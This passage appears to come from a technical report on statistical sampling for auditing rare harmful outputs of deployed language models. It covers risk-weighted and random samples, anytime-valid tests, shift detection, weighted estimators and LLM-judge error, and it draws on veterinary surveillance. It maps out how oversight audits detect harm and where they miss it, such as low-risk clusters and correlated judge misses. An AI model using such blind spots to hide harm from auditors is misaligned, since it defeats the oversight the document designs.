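| 95% | 2,995 | 0 | 2,995 | 95% |

Audit sensitivity drops to its minimum only if the high-risk clusters contain none of the harm. Keeping that minimum at 50% requires about 600 extra outputs, and the sample is still a third the size of a purely random one. Raising it to 90% eliminates most of the reduction in sample size.

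For rarer harms, even a modest floor requires many random outputs. At a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a floor of 50% takes about 6,900, and an auditor who can read only 3,000 cannot get a floor above 26%.

### Choosing the split

An auditor who must convince a sceptical regulator should set the minimum random share first, because a regulator who distrusts the risk scores will count only the random samples as evidence. If the goal is only to have the best chance of finding harm, the auditor can calculate the split from their confidence in the scores.

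Suppose the scores are right with probability c, and otherwise all the harm lies outside the high-risk clusters. At first, a high-risk output is more likely to be harmful than a random one, unless c is very low. But every clean high-risk output makes it more likely that any harm is elsewhere. The auditor should switch to random outputs once they offer the better chance. If A is the adjusted risk of the high-risk group and p is the design prevalence, this happens after about

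ln((A - 1) × c / (1 - c)) / (A × p)

high-risk outputs. In the running example, that is about 260 outputs if the auditor is 50% confident in the scores, 575 at 90% confidence and 920 at 99%.

No single percentage of the budget is ideal to keep random, because the formula for the number of high-risk outputs to read doesn't depend on the total budget. An auditor with 90% confidence and a budget of 500 outputs should read only high-risk ones. With a budget of 3,000, the same auditor should read 575 high-risk outputs and 2,425 random ones. Averaged over the chances that the auditor is right or wrong, harm is found 99% of the time with that split, compared with 95% for an entirely random sample and 90% for an entirely high-risk one.

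This calculation assumes the scores are either right or badly misleading. If they were merely uninformative, high-risk outputs would be harmful as often as random ones, so reading them would be no worse than reading a random sample. The random part of the budget is meant to catch harmful outputs in areas that the scores rank as safe.

### Correcting the risk scores

The random part also provides data for correcting the scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this with tax audits. Alongside its targeted audits, the IRS examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year. The random audits reveal new kinds of non-compliance and supply the training data for a model that helps choose the targeted ones. The IRS does not train that model on the results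 of targeted audits.

Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Each year, an algorithm picked 600 returns from more than 10,000. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random selection, but the model's estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Choosing 10% of the returns at random reduced that error to 6.1%. The amount recovered fell only to $41.3 million, a difference within the margin of error.

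The simulation supports a random share for measurement but not for detection, since the algorithm with no random share recovered the most money. Henderson and colleagues suggest that model errors and yearly changes in the returns accidentally gave that algorithm enough variety. They warn that this variety may not be enough in a larger population.

Random outputs reveal some mistakes in the scores faster than others. If an auditor reads 1,000 random outputs a month, a new failure that affects 1 in 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of appearing in the first month and a 95% chance within three months, whichever clusters it is in. Re-estimating the relative risk takes much longer. In the running example, the auditor would need about 15 months to collect ten harmful outputs from the low-risk group.

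The auditor must also read every output that the random draw selects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether researchers at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. It recommends choosing some of the work at random, or by stratified sampling, to track trends, and relying more on signs of risk when failures are rare. Its auditors may drop a case after a preliminary look unless the case was selected at random. Similarly, an auditor of model outputs who skips long or tedious conversations no longer has a random sample.

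### Why the auditor cannot stop at will

The calculations so far assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Auditors often prefer to decide where to read next and when to stop as results come in, but doing so can invalidate a confidence statement.

Suppose the true harm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and the auditor wants to claim with 95% confidence that it is lower. A sample of 2,995 outputs with no harmful ones would support the claim, and would occur by luck 5% of the time. If a harmful output turns up, the auditor might keep reading until the total reaches 4,742, because one harmful output in a planned sample of that size would also support the claim. A second harmful output would extend the audit to about 6,290, and a third to about 7,750. The chance of making the false claim at one of these four points is about 11%, more than twice the stated 5%, and it approaches 100%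 if the auditor keeps extending the audit without limit.

An auditor can avoid this problem by fixing the maximum sample size in advance and reporting a failure at the first harmful output. For more flexibility, the auditor can use an anytime-valid method, which keeps its error rate no matter how often they check the results or when they stop.

These methods work like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 1 in 1,000. Each clean output multiplies the money by about 1.0005, and each harmful one halves it. If the harm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the gains and losses balance on average, and if it is higher, the auditor loses on average. So if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, and an auditor who reaches 20 can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.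 Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

With these bets, the auditor needs 5,987 clean outputs to reach 20, twice as many as in the fixed sample, and about 1,385 more for every harmful output. Betting more aggressively would finish a clean audit sooner but lose more on each harmful output.

### An adaptive audit with a valid conclusion

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to audits in which earlier results determine which group of requests the auditor samples next. The audit tests two hypotheses. The first is that the model performs adequately in every group above a certain size, and rejecting it means that the auditor has found a weakness. The second is that, within a set number of observations, the auditor's search will settle on groups where the model performs inadequately. If this hypothesis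 is rejected, the model has passed that particular audit.

A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before the auditor has made the set number of observations, because the search might still succeed. They also prove that, as this number grows, a pass comes to mean that the model has no weak group, but only if the search is sure to find a weak group eventually if one exists.

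The test used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The simulated model was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics, but its chemistry accuracy varied across four versions. It fell to 25% to 40% in one version, was higher in two others, and was above 90% in the fourth, which had no weakness. An adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after each answer and used it to look for questions the model was likely to get wrong. A stratified auditor sampled evenly across known groups of questions. Each auditor could check up to 250 answers.

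The adaptive auditor detected the weakness in chemistry much more often than the stratified auditor, which often passed the weak model. That pass was technically correct, because the stratified auditor's search had not found the weakness, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake it for evidence that the model is robust. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could finish in 15 to 25 questions. When the model had no weakness, all the methods usually passed it, but the adaptive auditor needed many more questions to do so.

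The method also worked on a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. The system agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories.

These weaknesses were far larger than most harms in deployed models. Even in the mildest simulated case, the model got at least 23% of the chemistry questions wrong. If a cluster's harm rate is 1% and the acceptable limit is 0.1%, a bet designed for exactly those rates needs more than 210 outputs on average, all from that cluster. In the experiments, a group also had to make up at least 5% of the population to count as a weakness, so a jailbreak template in 0.1% of traffic would not have qualified.

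### Carrying evidence forward

Veterinary services repeat their surveys, often every year, and a clean survey last year is evidence about this year too. Knopf, Schwermer and Stärk (2007), in *A stochastic simulation model to determine the sample size*, give a formula from Hadorn and colleagues (2002) for the sensitivity that the next survey needs:

(confidence wanted - confidence carried over) / (1 - confidence carried over).

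This is the formula for the targeted part of a combined audit, with earlier evidence replacing the random part. Hadorn and colleagues used this approach to cut a Swiss survey from 2,325 cattle herds to 415. A sample of 415 has only about a 56% chance of detecting a disease present in 0.2% of herds, the usual Swiss threshold. To reach 99% confidence overall, they needed about 98% confidence from the earlier evidence.

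Before carrying confidence over, the analyst must reduce it to allow for new infections. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway, does this with a standard rule. If the probability that the disease is present was P after the last survey, and the probability of a new introduction since then is I, the probability before the next survey is

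P + I - P × I.

The table applies this rule to an auditor who was 95% sure after the last audit that the harm rate was below 1 in 1,000 and wants to be 95% sure again.

| Chance that a new failure has appeared since the last audit | Random outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 184 |
| 5% | 719 |
| 20% | 1,791 |
| 50% | 3,043 |

An auditor who starts from even odds with no earlier evidence needs 2,943 outputs, so a 50% chance of a new failure removes all the benefit of the earlier audit.

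The chance of introduction also limits how much confidence a long run of clean surveys can build up. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, studied Australia's monitoring for polio, which had about an 8% chance each month of detecting the virus if 1 in 100,000 people had it. They put the chance of a new introduction at about 0.3% a month. If I is the chance of introduction and S is the sensitivity in each period, confidence after a clean result levels off at

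(1 - I/S) / (1 - I).

For Australia, the limit on confidence was 96.9%, which would take about ten years to reach. The same formula gives a much lower limit for rare harms from language models. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, testing 3,000 random outputs a month has a 26% chance of detecting the harm. With a 20% monthly chance of a new failure, confidence never settles above 29%, even if every audit is clean.

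The chance of introduction is often little more than a guess. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, which analyzes a sheep and goat disease, started with values of 1% and 5% a year. The disease then reappeared in Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak, which suggests a chance closer to 12% a year.

Infections that the last survey missed can matter more than new ones. The 2002 method assumed that their number stays roughly constant between surveys, which is reasonable only for diseases that spread slowly. Knopf and colleagues added spread between herds to the model. For one cattle virus, they found that undetected infections within Switzerland accounted for about 97% of the expected prevalence before the next survey, and imports for less than 2%. Smaller surveys leave more room for undetected infections, so a smaller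 sample this year may require a larger one next year. A jailbreak that users share could spread between audits in the same way.

Nigeria provides a rare test of confidence that builds up as time passes without a detected case. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) calculated in retrospect that after 23 months without wild polio, the country had an 85% probability of being free of it. Polio was then detected in Borno state in July 2016. By the time of official certification in 2020, the model gave a probability of 98%, and polio had not returned. Nightingale and colleagues consider both results consistent with what happened, though two outcomes are too few to show whether the probabilities are accurate. An earlier study had concluded that if the virus was still circulating, surveillance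 was more than 99% likely to detect a case by the end of 2015, but the virus was circulating and surveillance did not detect a case until July 2016.

### When the model or its use changes

The comparison with livestock is weakest when a developer updates the model. Most of a country's herds stay the same from year to year, and infection arrives in a few animals at a time. A model update can change the answers to every kind of request at once. For example, the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT was almost six times as high with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2.

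An auditor can therefore keep using earlier evidence while the model and its use stay the same. After an update, the auditor should assume a high chance of new failures unless there is evidence against it. The old risk scores may still rank clusters usefully, because some topics are likely to remain harder than others, but the auditor should be less confident in them. If that confidence falls from 90% to 50%, the high-risk part of the sample shrinks from about 575 outputs to 260 under the earlier formula, and the rest of the budget goes to random outputs.

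Comparing the old and new models directly could show whether the old evidence still applies. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give both versions the same prompts, score the answers and bet on a difference between the scores. The auditor can choose how large a difference to tolerate. They removed the safety training from three small open models to varying degrees, then tested for changes in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. It raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

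A test of that size would miss most changes in rare harms. If a harm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, the expected number of harmful outputs in 2,000 samples rises only from 0.2 to 1. Finding no change is therefore a weak reason to keep old evidence, although a detected change is a good reason to discard it.

Users can also change what they ask while the model stays the same, which alters the size of each cluster and perhaps its risk. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to detect such shifts. Its monitor repeatedly estimates how the data have changed, then tests whether the next item fits that estimate better than items sampled before the change. The auditor sets the average time between false alarms, and this guarantee held up well in experiments even when the earlier sample contained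 only 30 items. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes medical notes, monitors that updated their estimates detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms.

After an alarm, the auditor should recalculate the cluster sizes and trust the old relative risks less. The alarm does not show whether the new traffic is more harmful, so the auditor also needs a new random sample of outputs, which reflects the current mix of requests without adjustment.

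## Can a risk-weighted sample also show how common the harm is?

An auditor who samples risky clusters more heavily has to adjust the results before estimating how common the harm is. In the running example, high-risk clusters produce 5% of the traffic, their outputs are ten times as likely to be harmful as the rest, and 0.1% of all outputs are harmful. An auditor who reads 1,500 high-risk outputs and 1,500 others should expect about 10.3 harmful ones in the first group and 1.0 in the second. These harmful outputs make up 0.38% of the sample, nearly four times the true rate. *Surveillance Analysis and Sample Size Explorer (SASSE)*, a guide to planning wildlife surveillance, describes the same error in samples of animals that officials caught for other reasons, such as damage to property. If those animals are infected more often than the rest, the share that tests positive overstates how common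 the infection is in the whole population.

The auditor can correct the figure because they know how they drew the sample. Of ten million outputs a day, 500,000 are high-risk, so each of the 1,500 that the auditor reads represents 333 outputs. Each low-risk output in the sample represents 6,333. Multiplying the number of harmful outputs found in each group by that group's weight gives about 3,450 harmful outputs in the high-risk group and 6,550 in the rest. The total is 10,000, or 0.1% of the day's outputs.

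Veterinary surveys that estimate prevalence use the same weights. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* (Yang and Laven, 2021) gives the example of an investigator who tests ten pigs from each of five production stages on a farm with 180 pigs. Of the 50 pigs tested, 23 (46%) are infected. Sows are the most infected group, and they make up a third of the farm's pigs but only a fifth of the sample, so weighting raises the estimate to 51%.

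Prompts that someone picked for their difficulty have no such weights, because nobody knows what chance each one had of being picked. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get round this by fitting a line between earlier models' failure rates on challenging prompts and their failure rates in real traffic, then using it to predict GPT-5.4's rates. Replaying a uniform sample of real conversations, which needs no conversion, gave better predictions in six of nine categories. For failures whose rate changed by at least half, replaying also correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

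### Dividing by the chance of selection

Risk scores can give every output its own chance of selection. Suppose the auditor makes n draws from N outputs, and each draw picks a given output with probability p. Let y be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1943, is

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × the sum of y / (N × p) over all draws.

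N × p is the output's chance of selection divided by its chance in a purely random draw. A harmful output that was ten times as likely as average to enter the sample therefore counts as a tenth of a case.

If a model has produced only four outputs and one is harmful, its true harm rate is 25%. The auditor draws one output, with each output's chance of selection proportional to its risk score.

| Output | Risk score | Chance of selection | Estimate if A is the harmful one | Estimate if D is the harmful one |
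|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 62.5% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 0% | 250% |
| Average over many draws | | | 25% | 25% |

The average is right in both columns, even though the scores in the second are badly wrong. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for large data* (2019) gives a short proof. The auditor draws an output with probability p, and it contributes y/p when drawn, so its expected contribution is p × y/p = y.

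The auditor needs half as many draws as random sampling to get the same precision if A is the harmful output, and three times as many if D is. Wrong scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided that every output had a known chance of selection above zero.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples, but an auditor has only one sample, and its estimate can be far from the true rate. Suppose all the harm is in one cluster with 1% of the traffic and a 10% harm rate, and the risk score wrongly gives that cluster a hundredth of the average chance of selection. About 97% of samples of 3,000 outputs will contain no harmful output and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others will contain one harmful output and give an estimate of 3.3%, which is 33 times the true rate of 0.1%.

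The veterinary calculations of audit sensitivity depend on an assumed relative risk. Koutsoumanis and colleagues ran their whole analysis of chronic wasting disease with a relative risk of 2 and again with 5, because they could not be sure of the true value. Testing more animals in the same proportions would not have removed the dependence on this assumption. In a weighted estimate, by contrast, the scores only determine which outputs the auditor reads, and the labels record which of those are harmful.

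That also means the estimator is of little use when the auditor finds no unsafe outputs. The estimate and its usual margin of error are then both zero, so the auditor still has to calculate an upper bound.

### How much a weighted sample is worth

In the running example, about two-thirds of the estimated harm rate comes from a single low-risk output that happened to be harmful. The sample has a 36% chance of containing no such output, which would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Two such outputs would raise it to about 0.16%.

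Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, met the same difficulty when auditing a language model that had labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The model rarely flagged a job as remote by mistake, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. These misses were scattered among the many unflagged advertisements, where one advertisement read for the audit could represent 300. The largest unflagged group contributed most of the audit's uncertainty.

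Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, proposed a simple measure of how much unequal weights reduce precision. His effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Ten outputs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one output has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 3.3. The auditor's 3,000 outputs, half of them high-risk, have an effective sample size of about 1,660.

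*balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for survey weighting, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Risk-weighted sampling deliberately breaks this assumption, since harmful outputs should mostly have small weights, so the formula understates the sample's precision. Calculated directly, the 3,000 outputs estimate the harm rate as precisely as about 2,350 random ones would.

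The resulting estimate of prevalence is still less precise than one from a random sample of 3,000, even though the auditor has found nearly four times as many harmful outputs.

### Finding, estimating and bounding need different samples

The auditor in this example has taken too many high-risk outputs to estimate well how common the harm is. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman worked out the best way to split a sample between groups when estimating an average. In Neyman allocation, the number of outputs from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For a rare harm, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the harm rate. The auditor should therefore sample a group with ten times the risk about 3.2 times as heavily, which in the running example means taking 14% of the sample from the high-risk 5%.

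| Share of sample from high-risk clusters | Outputs for a 95% chance of finding harm | Outputs to estimate the rate to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same as traffic) | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 14% (Neyman allocation) | 1,900 | 81,000 |
| 50% | 790 | 123,000 |
| 90% | 480 | 599,000 |
| 100% | 430 | impossible |

Targeting high-risk clusters can cut the sample needed to find a case by a factor of seven, but it can cut the sample needed to estimate the rate by only 15%, because two-thirds of the harm lies in low-risk clusters, which the estimate must also cover. A stronger risk factor still helps much less with estimating the rate than with finding a case. If a group with 1% of the traffic has a relative risk of 100, reading only that group cuts the sample needed to find a case by a factor of 50. The best split between that group and the rest of the traffic reduces the sample needed to estimate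 the rate by about 40%.

Bounding the overall rate after a clean result calls for yet another split. If the auditor doesn't assume a relative risk, no split does better than sampling in proportion to traffic, because all the harm could be in the group they sampled least relative to its traffic. With 3,000 clean outputs, half of them from high-risk clusters, the 95% upper bound is then about 1 in 530, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random sample. If the auditor assumes a tenfold relative risk, the bound from the same evenly split sample tightens to 1 in 3,800, but most of its apparent strength comes from the assumption.

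Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, found a related weakness in Neyman allocation when the aim is to decide whether an update has made a model more or less accurate. An AI judge predicts the result for every prompt, and people label some prompts to correct it. Neyman allocation rarely picks prompts on which the judge is confident. If a person contradicted the judge on one of these, dividing by that prompt's tiny chance of selection would shift the estimate enormously. A betting test that stays valid at any stopping time must keep its bets small enough to survive such a result, so it gathers evidence slowly even if no contradiction occurs. In their tests, making the judge more accurate (99.9% instead of 93.3%) increased the number of labels that Neyman allocation required. Their own design sets a minimum chance of selection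 for each prompt, in proportion to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

Neyman allocation also requires standard deviations that the auditor doesn't know in advance. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that sampling rules that treat estimates from a small pilot as exact could have more than ten times the squared error of the ideal allocation. For rare harms the danger is the same as with Powell's food inspectors, because a group where the pilot finds no harm has an estimated standard deviation of zero and is not sampled again. The paper's method instead draws each standard deviation at random from the values that are still plausible given the data, so groups with few observations continue to be sampled. On a public collection of online comments, this method came within about 8% of the ideal and reduced squared error by 7% to 14% compared with an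 equal split.

Neyman's rule can be adapted to individual outputs by making each one's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its expected squared error (*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, 2026). In practice, it may be safer to sort the outputs into a few risk bands. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the disagreement among a small model's ten answers to each benchmark question to predict where a larger model would fail. Giving each question its own weight did no better than uniform sampling, because a few questions that were easy for the small model but not for the large one received huge weights. Sorting the questions into five bands and sampling at one rate within each band reduced the number of labels needed by an average of 22.9%. The formula also kept the rates fairly even, with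 no band sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The failures in this study were ordinary wrong answers, which are far more common than most harmful outputs.

### Pinterest's measurements

The closest thing to a large-scale test comes from social media. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) explains why uniform samples don't meet platforms' needs. Estimating prevalence to within 20% takes roughly 100 rule-breaking videos, but a uniform sample usually contains none that break the most sensitive rules.

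Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of all views that went to posts breaking a given rule. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ, both set to 1 in production, control how strongly views and scores affect selection. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so new material stays in the sample. A language model then labels the selected posts. Its mistakes are a separate source of error that weighting does not remove.

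In production, adding the risk score to the weights raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential. These factors don't show whether the estimates became more precise, because a sample can contain more violations and still give a less precise estimate, as in the running example.

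To measure precision, Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, with violating posts receiving 0.482% of the views. They varied γ and drew 500 samples of 10,000 posts at each setting. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Getting an interval that narrow without the scores would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%.

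At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the actual one because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate. The estimates were also 7.5% too high on average. Pinterest divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the known total, and *The Effect of Differential Recruitment, Non-response and Non-recruitment on Estimators* (2010) notes that this version is unbiased only as the sample grows large. With a single draw, the weight cancels out and leaves the uncorrected share. An auditor who knows how many outputs the log contains can divide by that number instead, which avoids this bias.

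The best exponent γ depends on how the probability of harm varies with the score. If the score were itself that probability, the square-root rule would suggest γ = 0.5. In Pinterest's simulation, the chance of a violation rises much faster than the score (roughly as the score's 4.5th power when scores are low), which explains why exponents between 1 and 2 did best. An auditor should therefore check this relationship before choosing an exponent. Dobi and colleagues recommend running a short pilot, then using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

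They also simulated deteriorating scores by making the scores of violating and harmless posts overlap more. Moderate deterioration widened the interval by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, while the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Even severely degraded scores were better than none, since weighting by views alone made the interval about 85% wider than with good scores. The deterioration could be detected from the falling number of violations in the sample, but not from Kish's effective sample size, which hardly changed. Pinterest monitors both.

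This test was fairly gentle because violating posts still scored higher on average than harmless ones, even in the severe case. A new kind of violation that the safety models consistently rate as harmless would behave more like output D in the four-output example. In production, Pinterest compares the old and new scores whenever it updates a safety model, and has seen modest changes in the width of the intervals rather than shifts in the estimates. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal violations that both sets of scores rank very low.

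All of this concerns posts, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on model outputs. The formula would be simpler for a chatbot because most outputs have one reader, so the auditor can drop the term for views. Pinterest draws one sample a day and uses it to estimate rates for many countries and parts of the site. An auditor could likewise use one weighted sample to estimate rates by language or topic, with wider intervals for smaller groups.

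Pinterest also reuses the labels from its daily sample. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides posts into bands by risk score, estimates the violation rate in each band from that sample, and applies those rates to about 250 groups of users in experiments without further labelling. The method assumes that a given score implies the same violation rate in every group, which is much like assuming a relative risk. This held up reasonably well in about 300 checks against direct labelling, where the 95% interval contained the directly measured rate 92% of the time. But when one experiment filtered out high-scoring posts, the method estimated a 27% fall in one category, while direct labelling showed a 19% fall.

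### When the auditor draws whole clusters

Dobi and colleagues drew posts one at a time. An auditor who draws whole prompt clusters can use the same weighting method, replacing each output's chance of selection with its cluster's, but has to calculate the margin of error differently.

Suppose an auditor draws 20 clusters at random from 400 of equal size and reads 150 outputs from each. Two clusters yield 15 harmful outputs apiece and the other 18 yield none, so the estimated harm rate is 1%. The formula for 3,000 independent outputs gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. But the auditor really has only 20 independent observations, which are the clusters' harm rates. The variation among those rates gives a standard error of 0.67 points, nearly four times as large. This difference reflects the design effect, here measured from the sample instead of assumed. The usual 95% interval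 would extend below zero, which is a sign that two affected clusters are too few for that interval to be reliable.

In Yang and Laven's general version, if inspectors test every animal on the farms they select, all the uncertainty comes from differences between farms. If they test only some of the animals, a second term covers the variation within farms. The calculation is simpler when clusters have unequal chances of selection and the auditor draws them with replacement. Each draw then gives an estimate of the overall harm rate, which is the cluster's estimated number of harmful outputs divided by N and by the cluster's chance of selection. The variance of the final estimate is the variance of these estimates divided by the number of draws, which includes the error from reading only part of each cluster.

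The auditor must record the chance of selection at every stage. *Prevalence of bovine genital campylobacteriosis and trichomonosis of bulls in northern Nigeria* describes a survey that selected districts, then wards, then farms. The researchers could not work out what proportion of each ward's farms they had sampled, so they gave every bull in a ward the same weight. This does no harm if all the farms in a ward had the same chance of selection, but no one can confirm that from the data. The chances are easier to calculate for a log of model outputs, because the auditor can count the outputs in every cluster before drawing any.

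Precision then depends mainly on how many affected clusters the sample contains. The 30 harmful outputs in the example come from two clusters, so they provide little more information than two independent cases. Estimating how common the harm is to within a fifth requires about 100 harmful outputs if the auditor draws them independently. If harm is concentrated in a small share of clusters, the sample must instead contain roughly 100 affected clusters, and more if their harm rates differ widely.

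## How do a judge's mistakes change the sample size?

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that the judge labels every output correctly. But both human and model judges miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. An auditor can make up for misses by reading more outputs, but that doesn't correct false alarms, so someone has to check the flagged outputs.

### Missed harms

An audit finds a harmful output only if the sample includes it and the judge flags it. The auditor therefore multiplies the design prevalence p by the judge's sensitivity Se in the formula for a random sample:

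n = ln(1 - confidence) / ln(1 - p × Se).

For rare harms, this is almost the same as dividing the original sample size by Se. The table uses the running example, with a design prevalence of 0.1%.

| Judge sensitivity | Random outputs for 95% audit sensitivity | High-risk outputs for 95% audit sensitivity | Audit sensitivity with 2,995 random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 433 | 95% |
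| 80% | 3,744 | 542 | 91% |
| 50% | 5,990 | 868 | 78% |
| 20% | 14,978 | 2,171 | 45% |

A judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs raises the random sample by a quarter.

When the auditor reads several outputs per cluster, the sample size also depends on which harmful outputs the judge misses. In the earlier two-stage example, an auditor who reads thirty outputs per cluster needs 312 clusters. If the judge misses a random fifth of harmful outputs, the number rises only to 325, because an affected cluster usually yields several harmful outputs and the judge has to catch just one. If the judge misses everything in a fifth of the affected clusters, the auditor needs 390.

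### Repeated judging

Judging each output twice helps only if the judge doesn't repeat its mistakes. If its misses are independent, a judge with 80% sensitivity would catch 96% of harmful outputs in two attempts and over 99% in three. If it always misses the same kind of harm, and that kind makes up a fifth of harmful outputs, it would still catch only 80% after ten attempts. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) describe the same problem with pairs of blood tests in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. If both tests tend to miss the same infected animals, together they catch fewer infections than their separate sensitivities suggest.

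Adding different models as judges helps less than adding independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

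*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The judges were picking the better response in each pair, so the correlation may not apply to flagging harm. If misses were correlated that strongly, two judges with 80% sensitivity would together catch 86% of harmful outputs, compared with 96% if their misses were independent.

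Panels can still be useful. Dobi and colleagues compared labellers at Pinterest and found that, in one policy area, a majority vote of three models had as few false alarms as the most cautious models and missed less. Its sensitivity was still five percentage points below a single human reviewer's.

### Reviewing every flag

False alarms would make a clean audit almost impossible if every flag counted as a harmful output. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% (a specificity of 99%) would flag about 30 of 2,995 outputs even if all were harmless.

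Veterinary plans can assume perfect specificity because inspectors follow up every positive result. For follow-up, APHIS lists further tests at the original laboratory, confirmation by a different laboratory, and a return to the farm for more samples. Meletis and colleagues caution that the assumption may be unreasonable where a disease is endemic or where nobody runs confirmatory tests.

In a model audit, the equivalent is for an expert to review every flag. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a judge with perfect sensitivity would flag 100 harmful and 999 harmless outputs in every 100,000, or about ten false flags for each true one. The expert would review about 33 flags in the sample of 2,995.

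The ratio of false flags to true ones rises as harm becomes rarer, reaching about 100 to 1 at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. But the expert still reads only about 1% of the outputs the judge screens. An expert with time to read 3,000 outputs could review the flags from about 300,000, which is enough to test for a harm as rare as 1 in 100,000 if the judge misses nothing.

Reading only high-risk clusters would reduce the number of false flags for each true one to about 1.4 if the false-alarm rate were the same there, but the rate is probably higher. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take audio input, people checked 500 labels from an AI judge. The judge had flagged 43 of 314 safe responses, or 14%. All 43 were refusals that also discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting a legitimate alternative. Such responses are probably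 common in high-risk clusters. A false-alarm rate of 14% there would mean about 20 false flags for each true one.

As APHIS warns, confirmatory review also lowers sensitivity, because each extra check can wrongly clear a real case. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and the expert confirms 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 72% and the required random sample rises to 4,160. Running the judge model again is a poor substitute for expert review because it may repeat both its false alarms and its misses.

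An auditor could instead allow a certain number of flags. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* presents a calculator that finds both the sample size and the largest number of positives consistent with freedom from disease. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, harm at the design prevalence of 0.1% raises the share of flagged outputs only from 1% to 1.1%. The auditor needs about 115,000 outputs and a limit of about 1,200 flags to have a 95% chance of detecting that difference and a 95% chance of passing a harmless model.

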